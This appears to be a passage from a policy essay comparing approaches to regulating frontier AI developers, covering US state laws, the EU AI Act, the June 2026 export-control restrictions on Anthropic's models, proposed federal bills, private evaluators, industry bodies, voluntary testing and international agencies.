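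California's SB 53 came first, taking effect in January 2026. A large developer must review its framework every year and, if it makes a significant change, publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model when it releases one, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including any failure by a developer to follow its own framework. Anthropic saw this as the law's main value, since several leading companies already published such frameworks voluntarily and could otherwise have weakened them under competitive pressure. Wu (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* that Anthropic was also the first major company to publish a compliance plan.

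California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours in an emergency, and the draft Great American AI Act sets the same deadlines. California's definition of an incident is precise enough to tell a company whether it must report, but it is also narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a company that lost its most dangerous model to a foreign intelligence service might not have to tell the state until somebody was hurt.

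New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation, and the statute allows $3 million for later ones. The Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027. Unlike the California and New York laws, it requires large developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. This is the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under the other two laws, the public mostly has to trust a company's own account of whether it followed its framework, unless the state investigates.

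The European Union's AI Act goes further into what developers must actually do. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. (Providers of open models escape the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.) For models that do pose systemic risk, the provider must also:

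- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, in which people try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks across the EU;
- record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its computers against attack.

The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The American fines are small enough that a company might treat one as a cost of doing business, although it would still have to explain the violation to customers and the press.

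"Without undue delay" and "assess and reduce" are broad terms, and an official but voluntary code of practice supplies much of the detail. Its deadlines for a first incident report run from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Developers can show that they comply with the act by following the code. The code was meant to clarify companies' obligations, but Meta refused to sign it in July 2025. Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, complained that it created legal uncertainties and went beyond the act.

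None of the four laws lists tests that a model must pass. According to Ziosi, California lets companies design their own methods because they hold most of the expertise. The American Enterprise Institute argues that mandatory disclosure is the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements to keep up. The laws therefore give developers considerable certainty about procedure but leave the technical content open. They give the public much less certainty, because a company that honestly publishes a weak safety plan and follows it has done most of what the American laws require.

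### The restrictions of June 2026

Congress had passed no comparable law when the federal government decided that some models were too dangerous to leave on sale. The weeks that followed are the best evidence so far of how officials use their discretion without a statute written for the purpose.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut both models down for everybody. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Ten days earlier, as Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all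 safer* pointed out, the White House had chosen voluntary reviews and disclaimed mandatory licensing.

The legal basis was export control, the body of law that stops American companies from selling weapons technology or advanced chips to hostile countries. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, wrote that the government probably used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. These letters take effect at once, without the usual draft and comment period. Commerce had used them to block chip sales to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

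Bloomberg published the letter four days later, and the law Commerce relied on fit the order poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce cited two provisions. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to foreigners of every nationality and named no such use. The second, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

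Even if the models were a technology that Commerce could control, somebody who types a question to Fable from Paris may not have received an export, because the user gets an answer and never sees the model's weights. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access within them. Under Commerce's own rules, potential access to a technology doesn't count as a release, though it could argue that foreign companies use distillation to copy a model's abilities, asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. On 23 June a legal technology company sued, disputing that use of the models was an export.

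The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found no clear reason why the government had singled out Anthropic, and noted that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing one.

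In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to conditions, including that it look for security risks and address them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). "Alignment" could mean a repaired safeguard or something much more political, and there is no statute readers can check to find out which.

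The government treated OpenAI more gently. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release. Altman told his staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", Babu reported for Reuters. The government gave no legal basis, since a request doesn't need one. But the request must have been hard to refuse, because OpenAI had just watched a rival lose its two best products in an evening. OpenAI agreed because it thought this was the quickest way to a public release, but it added that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

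The Anthropic order had faults like those of King Rex's laws. It applied to one company, was issued in secret without specific reasons, contradicted a policy announced ten days before, and required the company to sort its customers in a way that it could not. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in a critique of the episode that all software has vulnerabilities, and asked whether the government could now shut down an American AI company whenever somebody found a vulnerability.

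But the episode is better evidence about procedure than about the decision itself. If Sacks described the flaw accurately, the government was right to worry, and a law that forbade it to act would have been worse than a clumsy order. The order also rested on a statute. In 2018 Congress gave Commerce sweeping powers, with chips and weapons in mind, but said very little about when the department could use them on something like Fable. Granting a power by statute doesn't restrain its use unless the statute also sets out the grounds for using it.

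Supporters of an agency can cite the same events, because somebody would have to run the evaluation process that was missing. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blamed the 18-day shutdown on the lack of a trusted, standard process for evaluating models and of proportionate remedies for problems. Rozenshtein likewise wanted Congress to provide meaningful standards and a defined procedure if the federal government is going to switch models on and off.

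### A duty of care

In September, Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) tried to agree on such a law. Their bill would have imposed a duty of care, requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the government could have blocked a model it judged unsafe, and that the developer could have challenged the decision in federal court. The bill would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

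Three days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) also reported that the Commerce Secretary could have required a developer to prove it was taking reasonable steps, and could have sent government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable".

A duty of care limits officials because they cannot invent a requirement and punish a company for missing it. They have to show that the company behaved unreasonably, and a judge can disagree. American courts have a rough formula for this, which Judge Learned Hand gave in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is owed if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

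*B* < *P* × *L*

If an attack would do $1 billion of damage, and an inadequate safeguard creates a one in 10,000 chance of it, a company should be willing to spend up to $100,000 on fixing the safeguard. If the chance is one in 100, the figure is $10 million. Engineers may have studied the same model, but their estimates of that chance might well differ this much, so two honest companies could reach very different conclusions about what the law required.

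Fuller thought a legislature could sometimes make law clearer by using words like "reasonable", which rely on common-sense standards that people have already developed in ordinary life. Drivers have a century of shared experience of careful driving, but nobody has that kind of experience with models that can break into corporate networks. Until courts or regulators build it up, a duty of care would do more to protect companies against arbitrary orders than to clarify what they must do.

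*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) described the senators' bill as the only one with a chance before 2027. President Trump suggested that existing powers were enough. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

### A judge's permission before a model is blocked

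Anthropic's leaked draft bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before acting against a model. Under the senators' plan, the government would block a model and the company could then sue.

Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a model can run a serious cyberattack. The evaluator has 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell Commerce of an imminent risk. Commerce then petitions the court and has to make a detailed case of its own. Hashim notes that the court decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. It also has to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. It can grant the order only if the danger is foreseeable, imminent and large enough to meet the casualty or damage threshold, which Anthropic took from California's law.

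Hashim thinks Anthropic set the bar this high to protect itself after a capricious administration had attacked it. That seems plausible, and self-protection is a respectable reason to want a judge involved, but it's a poor basis for deciding how high the bar should be.

The critics' main objection is that a court applying this test would often act too late or not at all. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft requires judges to weigh the harm from blocking a model but has no provision about the harm from leaving it on sale. The word "imminent" is also a problem. If the chance of somebody using a model to make a biological weapon is one in a thousand on any given day, Commerce could never show that an attack was about to happen, yet the chance over a year would be about 31%. A generous judge might decide that the risk was imminent even if the attack was not,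 but neither Commerce nor the company could count on that.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a statement answering the critics by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and the law should guard against its abuse, and that courts can already act quickly on urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and said it was probably time to revisit the thresholds. He also said the bill would leave the government's other national security powers and export controls in place.

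Mowshowitz, a writer on AI and one of the bill's harshest critics, replies that workplace accidents are a bad comparison because some AI disasters could not be undone. He wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards, through a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge. He notes that the government has already taken down Fable 5 without such a procedure.

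Cimino's point about export controls weakens his own case. Stanciuc reported that the draft would bar any agency or official other than Commerce from suspending a model, but Commerce is the department that sent the June letter. If the draft leaves its export powers unchanged, officials in a hurry could ignore the court procedure and send another letter. The draft's strictest limits would then apply to the open, reviewable way of stopping a model, with hardly any on the secret way.

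The workplace law that Cimino seems to have had in mind offers a better compromise. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, a judge can order a halt to an imminent danger without first hearing the employer, but such an order expires after at most five days. A statute for AI could similarly allow a short emergency block that lapsed unless the government proved its case at a hearing. Five days off the market would be expensive for a developer, though much less so than 18, and the developer would know when the restriction had to end.

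### What a statute needs to fix

Hashim's remaining complaint about the Anthropic draft is that it could not adapt. Commerce would never have the power to set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe enough, and the draft would override many of the state laws that might have filled the gap. The case for legal certainty doesn't require anything so rigid. In June, Anthropic lacked a published ground for the order, evidence it could contest and a deadline for an independent review of the decision. It would have needed all of these whichever test the government had used to find the flaw.

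| Settled in the statute | Open to revision |
|---|---|
| The dangers that justify blocking a model | The tests that show whether a model poses them |
| Who may issue an emergency order, how long it lasts and which court reviews it | The evidence that evaluators should collect |
| The duty to protect model files from theft | The particular security measures |
| The notice that developers get before a new technical standard applies | The standard itself |

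The pass mark is the hardest item to assign to either the legislature or the regulator. Experts can measure how often a model gives a beginner real help with making a pathogen, and they should be free to improve the measurement. But whether a rate of 2% is tolerable, given the same model's benefits to medicine, is a political question, even though expressing it as a number makes it look technical. A legislature could state in general terms the level of danger it is willing to accept and require the regulator to publish each pass mark with its reasons, so that legislators could overrule it.

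Fuller's requirements would apply to these revisable standards too. A regulator can publish a new test, give developers six months' notice and let them finish a training run under the old one. It could not always give that much notice, because a working safeguard may fail within days. The statute would have to specify when the regulator may skip the notice period, and for how many days.

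## The case for private evaluators, an industry body or voluntary testing

A regulator that gives developers six months' notice of a new test has to know what to test for, and many people doubt that a government office can. Most engineers who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Others work for small outside groups such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what models can do on their own. A few top researchers reportedly earn more in a year than CAISI's entire budget, so the office will struggle to hire people like them. Even if it hired such people, its methods might be out of date before it finished consulting the public on them.

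People who take this view disagree about who should do the testing instead. Some want the government to license private evaluators, while others want the industry to pay for a single body of its own. The Trump administration has mostly asked the companies to cooperate.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the general case for private evaluators in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, but that if companies regulate themselves, nobody whom the public elected decides how much danger is acceptable. Their scheme divides the work:

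1. The government chooses an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they have a way of achieving that outcome.
3. Every carmaker has to hire one of these regulators and follow its requirements.
4. The government checks the results, and takes away the licence of any regulator whose clients miss the target.

The private regulators compete for clients. One might inspect a car's software before sale, and another might monitor the cars on the road. Carmakers will prefer whichever is cheaper and less of a nuisance, so a regulator can profit by inventing a better method. A lax regulator won't profit for long, because its clients' cars will crash and it will lose its licence.

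Evaluators are harder to judge by results in frontier AI than in car safety, because the government can count car crashes every month but AI catastrophes are rare. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe among an evaluator's clients is 0.1% a year if the evaluator is careful and 1% if it is careless. The careless evaluator still has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904), compared with 99% for the careful one. The government would probably have no grounds to punish either. It would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as near misses or what a second evaluator found when it repeated the work.

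### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan included a version of this scheme in their draft Great American AI Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, CAISI would license independent verification organizations, and any frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one. In July 2026, about seven weeks after releasing the draft, the two representatives introduced a revised version of its frontier-safety provisions as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill is pending in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page, and will lapse when the new Congress begins in early January.

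The revised bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the ones below it.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | None, but it must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
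| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed evaluator of whether its precautions are good enough |

Perhaps five companies are in the top tier. Unlike California's law, the bill would also count the theft of a model's weights as an incident even if nobody got hurt.

The Commerce Secretary would appoint a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license the evaluators. Each applicant would submit a plan setting out its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if its methods became obsolete or it was no longer independent of the industry. An evaluator would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the evaluator had reported the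 problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

Supporters like the bill because it leaves the choice of tests open. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, praises it for not freezing "a single testing method into statute". King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* makes much the same argument for licensing evaluators rather than writing detailed technical standards into law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought the private evaluators in the earlier draft could also stop officials from inventing a safety problem to block a company they disliked, but it worried that the industry might capture the licensing system.

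But the Under Secretary has to find that "every element" of an applicant's plan is adequate, which takes some of the knowledge that the government supposedly lacks. Judging a plan is easier than writing one, and the bill provides for panels of outside experts. Still, the government would need good technical staff to run this system, even if private firms did most of the work.

The outcome that evaluators have to verify is also very loose. It is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits, and the worst plausible disaster would cost $10 trillion. An evaluator who puts the chance of disaster at one in 1,000 gets an expected loss of $10 billion and passes the model, while another who puts it at one in 200 gets $50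 billion and fails it. Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to decide how much danger to accept, but this formula leaves much of that decision to whichever firm the developer hires.

The developer would also pay that firm. For the simpler yearly audit, the bill bars developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. It has no matching clause for the licensed evaluators, and leaves their conflicts of interest to rules that the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write.

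### What happens when a developer fails

Suppose that Larch, the imaginary company behind Heron, has grown into the top tier, and its evaluator finds that Heron's safeguards against biological misuse are too weak. The evaluator sends its report to Larch and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Larch can't ask for a gentler draft before the government sees it. Larch has 14 days to say what it will do. The evaluator then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of getting the report, Larch must send the government its response and the evaluator's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

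If Larch does almost nothing in response, the evaluator will say so, and the public may read about it. But the bill's penalties, up to $1 million a day, are for things like failing to hire an evaluator, withholding records or skipping a report. Leaving the weak safeguards in place isn't listed. Bullock found a similar problem in the original draft, where a developer could meet the formal requirements and ignore its auditor's advice. The revised bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might fix this. Commenting on the original draft, Bullock advised putting the power to require corrective action in the statute, because courts have become sceptical of agencies that read their rule-making authority broadly.

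The government has much more power in an emergency. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The word "imminent" may be less of a problem here than in Anthropic's leaked draft, because the FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon tomorrow might therefore qualify even if nobody was planning to make one yet.

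A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. No federal official could use any other power to restrict a model on these grounds, so Commerce could not send another export-control letter like the one in June unless it gave a different reason.

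This emergency power also weakens the protection that Cato saw in private evaluators. The Secretary can act without waiting for an evaluator's report, and presumably even if the evaluator found nothing wrong. The company would then depend mainly on the hearing and the courts for protection.

### An industry body like FINRA

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a single testing body in July 2026. According to Bloomberg's account in Claims Journal, a board of independent technical experts would review models as part of a standards organisation under federal oversight. The industry would pay for the experts and the computing power. The organisation would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who don't often agree, all praised the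 plan.

Hassabis compared his organisation to FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private nonprofit, but a firm that sells securities to the public generally has to join it. It writes rules for its members, examines their books, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions. Members' fees cover FINRA's costs, so it doesn't depend on Congress for a budget or have to follow civil service pay scales. Both freedoms would help a body trying to hire AI researchers.

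Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the administration's own version, which would create an independent AI regulator reporting to the SEC. Wall Street firms would help the AI companies set the safety standards, since banks had good reason to fear models that could break into their systems. Officials also hoped to give developers more certainty after June's sudden restrictions. Bloomberg could not find out what tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it or what exactly the SEC would do. The SEC is a slightly odd choice, because its staff know about company accounts and share prices, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet sold shares to the public.

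One big advantage of a single body over competing evaluators is that a developer who dislikes its verdict can't go to another. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and few of them matter much to its budget. But an AI version might have only six members, each paying a large share of the costs and competing directly with the others. They might agree on tests that all six already pass. They could also favour requirements that a start-up or a company with open models would struggle to meet.

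FINRA's record with powerful insiders is mixed. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had served on the board of FINRA's predecessor, and its examiners visited his brokerage for years without uncovering the fraud. FINRA said he had run the scheme through an advisory business outside its authority. An AI industry body could have the same problem if its authority covered the models that companies sell but not the more capable ones they use internally.

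The Constitution also limits what a private regulator can do. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private AI body that stopped a launch on its own authority would be open to the same challenge, so a federal official would probably have to confirm the order.

### The case for asking nicely

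Voluntary testing needs no new statute and can start at once. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argued for it in May, when the White House was considering a review system for frontier models. They doubted that the president could force companies to take part. President Biden had used the Defense Production Act to require information about AI tests, but that law is mainly for getting factories to supply the military. Ball and Frazier thought the emergency economic powers and communications laws were even less suitable.

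They proposed that a developer with a much more capable model should give it to CAISI two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found that the model could attack important computer systems, it would warn CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA's director could then decide that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently. That decision would make an existing fund available to help hospitals, local governments and others find and fix their weak points before attackers had the model.

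Ball and Frazier thought companies would agree because they would look terrible if they skipped the test and attacks followed, and because cooperation would make a compulsory scheme less likely. Their plan makes good use of a few weeks' warning, and it doesn't require anybody to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell. It works best for cyberattacks, where defenders can patch their software in time, but a hospital can't do much in three weeks about a model that helps people design a new virus.

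CAISI already had some of the agreements this plan needed. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let its predecessor test their models. On the day Ball and Frazier's article appeared, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

Trump's executive order followed on 2 June. It created a voluntary review of up to 30 days and put the National Security Agency in charge of the cyber tests. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a passage stating that nothing in its section of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, reports that the order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate AI-assisted searches for software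 flaws and the distribution of patches. It warns businesses that rely on frontier models to expect delays in getting new ones.

The Fable order came ten days later under export control powers, which Ball and Frazier hadn't discussed. After that, a developer deciding whether to volunteer had to consider what might happen if it refused, so the promise not to require a licence meant less than it had on 2 June.

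Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would see the unpublished testing framework. The large developers could at least discuss the draft with officials at the White House in August. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. Some secrecy is sensible, since a published test for bioweapons knowledge could help both people who train models to pass it and people who want the weapons. But the government could publish who does the testing, how long it takes and what happens afterwards without revealing much sensitive information.

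### The September accord

The agreement of 29 September, formally named the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as Duball reports, moved from testing models to auditing companies. Each company promised internal controls, outside audits and a board committee that would read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. According to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. Amodei, who signed it, told reporters that how to deal with the risks was "still under discussion".

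The arrangement closely resembles what American law has required of publicly traded companies since the Enron scandal. Jay Clayton, whose task force oversees the accord, used to chair the SEC, so the resemblance is not surprising. But an accountant checks a company's books against rules the profession has refined for a century, and nobody has comparable rules for deciding whether a company has its AI models under control.

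On 3 December the companies and the task force set deadlines for four goals of the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. Stan reports that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January, after the deadline for hiring auditors. The companies may therefore choose their auditors before they settle the standards for the audits. The auditors could help write good standards, but they could also help write ones that their new clients already meet.

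### OpenAI's blueprint

On the day of Trump's executive order, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a system between voluntary testing and licensing. Once CAISI had the staff and equipment, it would have to evaluate the most capable models and their safeguards before public release, and it could recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response. CAISI would also certify private assessors to examine the companies periodically, including the models they use internally and their progress in using AI to improve AI.

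CAISI could not approve or block a release. If it found that a model gave real help with making a biological weapon, the developer could publish that finding, explain why it disagreed and release the model the same day. If CAISI missed its deadline because it was short of staff or computing power, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI understandably doesn't want products delayed because a government office can't hire, but its deadline gives companies that dislike testing a reason to keep CAISI underfunded. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique that borrows the blueprint's title, observes that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI could keep up with every release. She also questions whether the country needs private assessors when there are only about five frontier developers. A government team might be quicker and more independent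 than a new private industry. Amodei, who would accept either public or private evaluators, disagrees with OpenAI mainly about whether the government can stop a release when the results are bad.

### Evaluators that developers choose and pay

Credit-rating agencies are the usual warning about private evaluators. Until around 1970, investors bought ratings to find out which bonds were safe. Then the agencies started charging the companies and banks that issued the bonds. By the early 2000s, a bank could show a bundle of mortgages to several agencies and hire the ones that offered the best grade. An analyst at Standard & Poor's wrote to a colleague that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that Moody's had given its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. 83% of the mortgage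 securities it gave that grade in 2006 were later downgraded.

A developer that shops around for a favorable evaluation can ruin the results even if every evaluator is honest. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed this for credit ratings in a 2009 paper. Suppose each of three honest evaluators has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that consults all three and keeps the best verdict has a 49% chance of getting a pass (1 − 0.8^3 ≈ 0.49). Evaluators will disagree a great deal about frontier models, and Skreta and Veldkamp found that the problem gets worse as the product gets more complex, because honest experts then disagree more.

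A government licence did little to prevent this. The SEC had officially recognised the leading rating agencies since 1975, and rules for banks and money-market funds encouraged them to rely on the agencies' ratings. From 2006 the SEC could revoke an agency's registration, but none of the big three lost theirs after the crash. Regulators find it hard to close a firm when only two others can take over its work. The market for AI evaluators would be at least as small. An evaluator with two clients in the FRONTIER Act's top tier may risk losing half its income if it offends one of them.

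Bullock expects the same under the Illinois audit law, with auditors competing to cause their clients the least trouble. He proposes federal rules on conflicts of interest and on who may hold a licence. The FRONTIER Act provides for such rules, and some of its other protections are better than any that applied to the rating agencies before 2008. Evaluators would report directly to the government. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to check a finding, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the evaluators were still independent.

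The bill also takes away one reason for evaluators to be careful. The victims of a disaster could not sue a licensed evaluator for missing the danger unless they proved wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence, and an evaluator that had followed the rules would be protected even then. Some protection makes sense, because few firms would do the work if one mistake could cost them billions. But a firm that can't be sued for carelessness and is unlikely to lose its licence has little reason to fear the consequences of careless work, apart from damage to its reputation.

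Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that the bill starts oversight too late because it lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time. Such records would help guard against lenient evaluators as well as dishonest developers, because a second evaluator could check what the first one knew when it passed the model.

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator and published it in 2013. For a random half of nearly 500 factories, the regulator assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, it also paid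 auditors more for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors repeatedly reported readings just below the legal limit, though the true figures were often well above it. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the plants began to pollute less. Engineers can check a chimney reading with a second probe, but two evaluators who run the same test on a model may still disagree about what the result means. The government could still apply the method to AI by collecting a levy from the top-tier developers, assigning each an evaluator for a fixed term and having CAISI repeat a sample of the tests.

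In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to the riskiest kinds of securities, but the final law only asked the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. The agencies opposed the change, and AI developers would probably oppose having their evaluators chosen by lottery. They could argue that they might get an evaluator who didn't understand their systems or who also worked for a rival. A regulator could address most of these concerns by drawing only from qualified firms and letting a developer reject one.

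Hassabis's plan would prevent companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, although the members could still press their common body to go easy on all of them. The government pays for CAISI's voluntary tests, which avoids the problem of fees. But CAISI depends on the companies for access, and if it publishes embarrassing results, the next company may be less willing to cooperate. A similar worry arises in aviation, where the FAA has delegated some certification work to Boeing's own employees.

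The auditors due by 31 December will have the fewest protections. They need no licence, and the accord has no penalty for a company that hires a friendly firm or ignores a critical one. Any of the six companies could strengthen these protections without waiting for Congress, by asking the task force to choose its auditor or by promising now to publish its auditor's report.

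## The case for an international agency

The six companies that signed the September accord are all American, and the auditors they hire will not examine models developed in Hangzhou or Paris. An American regulator with every power in the SAFE AI Act would have much the same problem. It could stop a Chinese company from selling a dangerous model in the United States, but if the company published the weights, Americans could still download them from a server abroad.

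Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) argue in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that national laws alone cannot deal with the risks of frontier AI. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so a stolen or published model could soon be running in dozens of countries. Someone could use it to design a pathogen in one country and release the pathogen in another, however good the second country's AI laws were.

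Competition also discourages governments from acting alone. Suppose two rival countries would both be safer if their developers spent three months testing each new model. If only one country requires the tests, its companies lose three months to their rivals, and the other country's untested models still threaten everybody. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, expect this pressure to grow as AI becomes more valuable to states. An agreement would relieve it only if each country could check that the other was complying. The fear is easy to exaggerate, though, because a country whose companies lead by a year would still be ahead after a three-month delay.

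Developers would also like countries' rules to match. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers countries and blocs other than the United States and China, and finds that they regulate similar subjects in very different ways. Seventeen of the twenty define which models they cover, but only the European Union and South Korea define them by a numerical property of the model itself. The other fifteen use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. These differences are a nuisance for companies, but governments could agree on a definition without creating an agency.

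### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

Governments license their own nuclear reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards, which do not by themselves bind states, and sends experts to countries that invite them. It does not approve reactors or shut down unsafe ones, although many people who want "an IAEA for AI" seem to picture a world regulator that does both. A separate treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994, obliges its members to have a national regulator and to let other members review their safety reports, but it has no penalties.

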